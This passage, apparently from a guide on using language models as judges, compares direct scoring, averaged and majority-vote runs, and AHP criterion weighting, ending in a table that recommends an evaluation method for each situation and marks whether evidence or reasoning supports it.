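He and colleagues recommend direct scoring for the strongest judges on well-defined tasks, and AHP or their combined method for smaller judges, unclear criteria or high stakes. Their results support the advice about strong judges, but averaged direct scores might work just as well for smaller judges. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found that a majority vote of three runs was more accurate than the average single run.

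The table gives a reasonable starting point until an evaluator has run a test. "Evidence" means experiments support the choice, and "reasoning" means it follows from arithmetic or argument.

| Situation | Simplest adequate method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers, strong judge | A detailed prompt and the average of about three direct scores | Evidence, but Lail and Markham tested averaging with reasoning switched off |
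| Two answers, weak judge | The average of about eight direct scores | Evidence that it beats one score; no direct comparison with AHP |
| Many answers | Direct scores to choose about ten, then comparisons in both orders | Reasoning, from the number of calls |
| Need for an audit trail | Yes-or-no criteria with equal weights, and a quotation to support each verdict | Reasoning; the evidence that this improves accuracy is mixed |
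| Criteria that rarely conflict | Equal weights, after removing duplicates | Reasoning, from the correlation between totals |
| Criteria that often conflict | AHP weights, with a separate request for each pair of criteria | Evidence, from Yang and colleagues, of a gain of about 2 to 3 points over equal weights |
| One fault makes an answer unacceptable | A separate check for that fault before any scoring | Reasoning |
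| A good reference answer exists | Criteria taken from the reference | Evidence, mainly for finding omissions and for legal answers |
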